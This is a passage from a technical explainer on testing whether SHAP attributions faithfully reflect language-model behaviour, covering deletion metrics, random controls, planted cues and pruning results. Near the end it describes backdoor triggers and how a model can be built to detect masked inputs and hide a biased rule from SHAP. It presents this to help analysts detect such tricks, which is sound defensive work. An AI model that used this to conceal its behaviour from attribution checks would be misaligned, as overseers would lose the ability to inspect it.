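Removing the top word lowers the probability by 0.60, and removing the top two lowers it by 0.70, so comprehensiveness averages 0.65 over these two sizes. The last column also gives the sufficiency, because removing the three lowest-ranked words leaves only the top one. With that word alone, the probability is 0.60, a loss of 0.30. With the top two, it is 0.85, a loss of 0.05, so sufficiency averages about 0.18.

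Removing units in groups reduces the number of model runs for long inputs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, splits the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups, so a curve takes at most 21 runs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. Both rank by the absolute size of the attribution. With SHAP this can mislead, because a word with a large negative value lowers the score, and removing it early makes the curve rise. Ranking by signed value avoids this problem when the curve is supposed to fall.

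#### When the measures disagree

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes another measure, the fraction of important tokens that must be removed before the model's decision changes. It cites a finding that the explanations that score best on this measure can score worst on sufficiency.

The two games from the section on removing tokens show how such conflicts arise. In both games, $a$, $b$ and $c$ each have an exact Shapley value of 1. Suppose the ranking breaks the tie by putting $a$ first. If either $a$ or $b$ is enough for a refusal, keeping only $a$ preserves 2 of the 3 points, but removing $a$ loses none. If both are necessary, keeping only $a$ preserves no points, while removing it loses 2. The ranking therefore does well on sufficiency in the first game and on comprehensiveness in the second, although the Shapley values are exact in both. A poor result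 can come from interactions between tokens as well as from a bad estimate.

Shilpika and colleagues also use infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output. It is typically the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes over many perturbations, so zero is perfect. In the game where either word is enough, SHAP predicts that removing $a$ will lower the score by 1 point, but the score doesn't change, so the squared error is 1. This is a more direct test than a ranking for an editor who wants to know what a deletion will do.

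The amount of text removed also affects the results of faithfulness tests. Some tests mask each token to a degree that depends on its attribution, so they can remove more of the prompt when a method gives high scores to many tokens than when it gives them to only a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information before comparing methods.

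Finally, papers differ on whether a high score on these metrics is good. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) defines its scores so that high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of the definitions above.

### Controls

A comprehensiveness of 0.60 means little by itself, since removing almost any word damages a prompt. Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG by masking the words it had most confidently marked as unsafe. The F1 score for detecting unsafe prompts fell from 88% to 66% with one word masked, 50% with two and 38% with three. These falls are large, but they don't show how much masking other content words would have lowered the score. Masking may also have made some prompts harmless, in which case classifying them as safe was correct but counted as an error.

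*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) compares the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of its extractive explanations with those of randomly chosen tokens. In a similar test of SHAP, the random tokens should match the chosen ones in number and type. If SHAP picked two verbs and a noun, the control should also remove two verbs and a noun, of similar length and from similar parts of the prompt. Otherwise the test may only show that verbs matter more than punctuation.

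One random set isn't enough, because it may include an important word by luck. An analyst can draw $B$ random sets, count the number $m$ that lower the score at least as much as the chosen tokens, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + B}$$

If three of 99 random sets do at least as well, $p$ is 0.04. A short prompt may not contain enough similar words to form 99 different sets, in which case the analyst can pool the comparison over many prompts.

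Removing the lowest-ranked tokens should change the score little. If it changes the score as much as removing the top-ranked tokens, either the ranking is poor or the score mostly reflects damage to the text. However, words that cancel each other out can rank low and still matter, so random tokens are the safer comparison.

If masking a word with an underscore changes the answer but deleting it or using a synonym doesn't, the underscore is a likely cause. Repeated runs need to resample both the coalitions and the model's answers, since both can vary by chance. Tropeano and colleagues average over three random seeds because LIME and KernelSHAP both use random sampling. Averaging reduces the noise, but three runs give only a rough idea of how large it is.

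#### Planted cues

The controls so far compare tokens whose true influence nobody knows. A planted cue is a piece of text whose effect the analyst has established in advance, so there is a right answer to compare the attribution with:

1. Add a rule to the prompt, such as "If the text mentions a lighthouse, answer B", and a sentence that mentions a lighthouse.
2. Replace "lighthouse" in that sentence with "windmill" and check that the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model isn't following the rule and the test can't continue.
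3. Add a similar word that the rule doesn't mention, such as "orchard", and check that replacing it changes nothing.
4. Compute the SHAP values and see whether "lighthouse" ranks well above "orchard".

The rule and the word are both necessary, so the attribution should be split between them. Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence about zebras into programming prompts, and this planted cue had no effect on the complete prompt.

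An analyst who can train the model can teach it to respond to a chosen cue. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, used backdoor triggers, which are words that a model has learned to associate with a particular label. They tested a defence that classifies many random subsets of an input's words and takes a majority vote. In film reviews where the triggers got past this defence, the five words that their own attribution method ranked highest included 89% of the trigger words on average. Triggers made up 54% of those five words, and the reported precision and recall imply three triggers per review, which would make 60% the maximum.

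The top five by Shapley value included only 49% of the triggers. But Wang and Jia computed those values for the model that classifies each subset, not for the vote they wanted to explain, because running SHAP on the vote would have multiplied the computation. The gap is therefore weak evidence against Shapley values.

Planted cues are usually simple and strong. A method that misses them is unlikely to find subtler influences, but finding them doesn't prove that the method can also find subtler ones.

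### When the test repeats the method

Suppose an analyst computes SHAP values by replacing words with underscores, then tests the ranking by replacing the top-ranked words with underscores. Each word's SHAP value already includes the effect of replacing it in the complete prompt. If an underscore in a certain place makes the model treat the prompt as a form to fill in, SHAP attributes the change in output to the word that was there. Replacing that word in the test changes the output again, so the ranking passes even if the model is reacting only to the underscore and the word itself doesn't matter.

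This circularity also distorts comparisons between methods. For a single word, comprehensiveness is the effect of leaving that word out using the chosen mask. Leaving out one word at a time with the same mask therefore always finds the word with the highest comprehensiveness. Integrated gradients doesn't use the mask, so it is at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it explains the model.

Testing a ranking with the same mask used to compute it is circular, but it can still catch some errors. If removing the top-ranked words barely changes the output, the ranking has failed as a guide to which words to delete. The analyst can learn more by computing the SHAP values with one replacement for the removed words and testing them with another, preferably one that leaves a sentence someone might write.

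Masking a word also damages the text, and this damage, rather than the missing word, may cause part of the change in output. A control can estimate how much. If masking "kill" lowers the probability of a refusal by 0.60 and masking similar verbs in harmless positions lowers it by 0.20, roughly 0.40 is specific to "kill", assuming that all the masks do about the same damage.

### The case against perturbation tests

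In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of this kind are unreliable for language models. They discuss explanations that models write about their own answers, but researchers also test those by removing words, so the objections also apply to tests of SHAP attributions. They organise the argument around three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020.

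The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence. They also cite evidence that models with similar performance can yield very different explanations.

The second assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But language models react to spacing, capital letters and punctuation. Removing a comma can change the answer, so it is unclear which prompts count as similar. An effect attributed to a missing word may be one that any small edit would cause.

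The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. But a model may ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still predict a sentiment after every word expressing sentiment has been removed, and models that answer questions without the information they need. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports a similar problem with generated biographies, where removing the important sentences has a limited effect because the model can write plausible text from memory.

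Odd text can also trigger behaviour such as a refusal, which is a particular problem when studying refusals. A model might refuse a masked prompt because the prompt is hard to understand, and the missing word would then appear to have been preventing a refusal. Herrewijnen and colleagues also distrust artificial counterfactuals, because text written by one model may contain patterns that another model can exploit.

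### How far better tests answer it

Repeated runs address much of the first objection. The analyst can compare the distributions of answers before and after an edit, as Rauba and colleagues do, or read the model's output probabilities directly.

For the second, we can compare the effect of masking with that of harmless edits. In the flight question from earlier sections, Mohammadi's ten rewordings each moved Muse Glimmer's log-odds by at most 0.50 when applied alone. Masking "or" moved them by 3.06, about six times as much, though replacing a word with an underscore is a stranger edit than rewording a phrase. An effect of 0.30 would have been within the range of the harmless edits.

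The objection about stored knowledge is partly a misreading of what the test measures. Suppose a document says that a company has its headquarters in Oslo, and the model answers "Oslo" with or without that sentence. Low comprehensiveness is then the correct result, because the output doesn't depend on the sentence's presence. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be evidence against the explanation. But the model might use the sentence when it is there and stored knowledge when it isn't, which would make the two redundant, like the two alarming words. Changing "Oslo" to "Bergen" in the document can distinguish the cases. If the answer becomes "Bergen", the model uses the sentence.

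Natural replacements make the edited prompts less odd, and reading the answers shows whether the model has refused or misunderstood. Matched controls measure the effect of editing itself. Comprehensiveness measures the joint effect of removing a group of tokens, so it doesn't assume that the tokens act independently. However, the group's effect doesn't show how much each token matters.

Some of the criticism is still valid. A natural replacement always has a meaning of its own, so it can't isolate the effect of removing a word. SHAP values are also computed mostly from broken prompts, and although a careful test afterwards can show whether the ranking is useful, it doesn't change how the values were computed. Tests based only on outputs can't distinguish two internal processes that give the same outputs for every prompt tested.

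### Faithfulness scores on pruned models

Tropeano and colleagues studied how removing parts of a model to make it more efficient affects faithfulness scores. They removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from each of five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and KernelSHAP on 200 examples from each of eight datasets. Removing eight layers often left accuracy almost unchanged but frequently changed the faithfulness scores noticeably.

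The table shows some of the results for LIME. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and SST-2 of film-review sentences that are positive or negative.

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, BoolQ | 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 |
| | 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 |
| | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 |
| | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 |
| Llama-2 7B, SST-2 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.108 |
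| | 4 | 0.491 | 0.233 |

In Llama-3, removing one layer cut comprehensiveness by more than three quarters, but it mostly recovered when four were removed. Accuracy stayed the same throughout. Llama-2 performed at chance on the film reviews, yet the explanations of its answers became more comprehensive. This is possible because an explanation can correctly identify the words behind a wrong answer.

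Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning can make explanations less faithful, but they also mention that scores may fall simply because the pruned model is less confident. Both measures are differences in the model's confidence. If a model is 90% confident in a yes-or-no answer and masking can bring it down to 50%, comprehensiveness can reach 0.40. If pruning has lowered its confidence to 60%, comprehensiveness can reach only 0.10 with the same masking, even for a perfect ranking. Comparing faithfulness scores between models is therefore risky unless the analyst adjusts for confidence or compares each score with the score for random tokens in the same model.

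The top-ranked words of the pruned model usually overlapped less with those of the unpruned model as more layers were removed. A SHAP analysis of the full model may therefore not apply to the compressed version that users receive. But agreement with the words people had marked stayed broadly stable, so checking plausibility alone would have missed the changes.

### SHAP on internal features

A more direct test of an attribution is to change what it ranks highly and measure the result inside the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using features inside the model instead of prompt tokens. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a model's activations. It rewrote the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small (2019) as combinations of 32,768 features, each of which ideally corresponds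 to one recognisable concept.

They trained a linear classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from these features and used SHAP to divide the classifier's score among them. They then steered GPT-2 by adding to one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features that were active often enough to study.

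SHAP's ranking had a weak but statistically significant correlation with the size of these effects (0.256). Its correlation with their direction was −0.054 and not significant, so the sign of a SHAP value didn't indicate which way steering would push the model. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network gave similar results, with correlations of 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction, the second again not significant.

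This is partly because SHAP explained the classifier, while steering tested GPT-2. A classifier can predict sentiment from a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to choose its next word, so SHAP's attributions could be exactly right for the classifier and still predict the steering results badly.

The second problem is the averaging. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation in the sentence and its average activation in 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed values over 2,000 sentences from the same collection as the background. Positive and negative differences then nearly cancel, and the sign that remains depends largely on which 100 sentences were in the background. The classifier's weights, which don't have this problem, correlated with direction at 0.410. The figure of −0.054 is therefore poor evidence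 about SHAP values for individual sentences. In a separate analysis of 100 sentences, those values did correlate with direction, but only at about 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the network.

SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects. For the network, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Even when two attribution methods find the same top tokens, an intervention is still needed, because methods that make similar assumptions can share their errors.

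Xie and Al-Moubayed also used planted cues. In 100 pairs of sentences, they either added a clause expressing sentiment or deleted the only word expressing it, then checked whether the attributions picked out the features that had changed. They measured this by the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but 0.52 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The problem is more basic in prompts, because SHAP divides the score among the units that are present. A missing instruction can't receive credit, even if its absence explains the answer.

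### Hiding a bias from SHAP

A developer can also build a model to mislead the test. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes models that detect perturbed inputs, which look different from real ones. Such a model decides real cases by a sensitive attribute such as race but switches to a harmless rule when an input looks perturbed, so SHAP's attributions mostly reflect the harmless rule.

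The same trick would work on a masked prompt. Suppose a prompt has 50 units and a hidden rule raises the log-odds of a refusal by 5 if the prompt contains a certain name, but only when no word is masked. Every sampled order completes the prompt only at its last step, so the unit added last is assigned the whole increase of 5. Each unit is last in one fiftieth of the orders, so each gets 0.1 from the rule. The values still add up to the correct total, but the name gets the same share of the 5 as every other unit.

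Masking any unit would lower the log-odds by 5, so the left-out effects would reveal that something is wrong. To find the name, the analyst has to use natural replacements. Replacing the name with another one leaves an ordinary prompt, so the detector isn't triggered and the refusal score falls by 5, while replacing other words with synonyms leaves the score high. A developer could train a better detector, but it would have to distinguish the analyst's edited prompts from those of ordinary users.

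#### A guarantee for one class of models

EnsembleSHAP protects against a different attack, in which an outsider changes some words of the input to alter the model's verdict while keeping those words low in the explanation. It works only for models that classify random subsets of the input and take a vote. If there are $n$ words and $z$ is a random subset, the score of word $i$ for the winning label $y$ is

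$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{n}\, P(\text{the vote on } z \text{ is } y \mid i \in z)$$

The scores add up to the label's share of the vote. Wang and Jia prove that the scores rank the words in the same order as the Shapley values of the vote, but unlike Shapley values, they are nonzero even for words with no effect. Computing the scores takes almost no extra work because the defence has already collected the votes.

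For a given input, the guarantee gives a minimum number of changed words that must appear among the $e$ highest-ranked whenever an attack alters the verdict by changing at most $T$ words. An attacker can influence only the votes on subsets that contain a changed word. To alter the verdict, the attacker has to win many of those votes, which raises the scores of the changed words. The guaranteed number can be zero, and the guaranteed share falls as the attacker changes more words. In the experiments, the guarantee holds with 99% confidence because the votes come from a sample.

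Masking is also less artificial here than in ordinary SHAP, since the deployed system runs on incomplete text. For the classification tasks, Wang and Jia also trained the underlying model on masked examples. But the guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot that reads the whole prompt once, or a dishonest developer, who controls the model as well as the input.

### What each test can support

People use SHAP rankings to make three claims of increasing strength: that a token matters in this prompt, that it matters across prompts, and that the ranking shows how the model works internally. An analyst should decide which claim to make before choosing a test.

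| Test | What a positive result supports | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people or with another attribution method | None of the three claims | Useful for finding candidates to test |
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency or a deletion curve with SHAP's own mask | The ranked tokens matter here, under that mask | Better than random tokens of the same number and type |
| Natural replacement in the complete prompt | The token matters here | Several replacements, repeated runs, and an effect larger than that of harmless edits |
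| Planted cue | The method can find cues of that kind | The model demonstrably follows the cue |
| The same edit on held-out prompts and rewordings | The token matters across prompts of that type | The prompts played no part in choosing the edit |
| Activation patching or steering | The changed component is part of the mechanism | Matched random components have less effect, and the model's answers change as well as the score |
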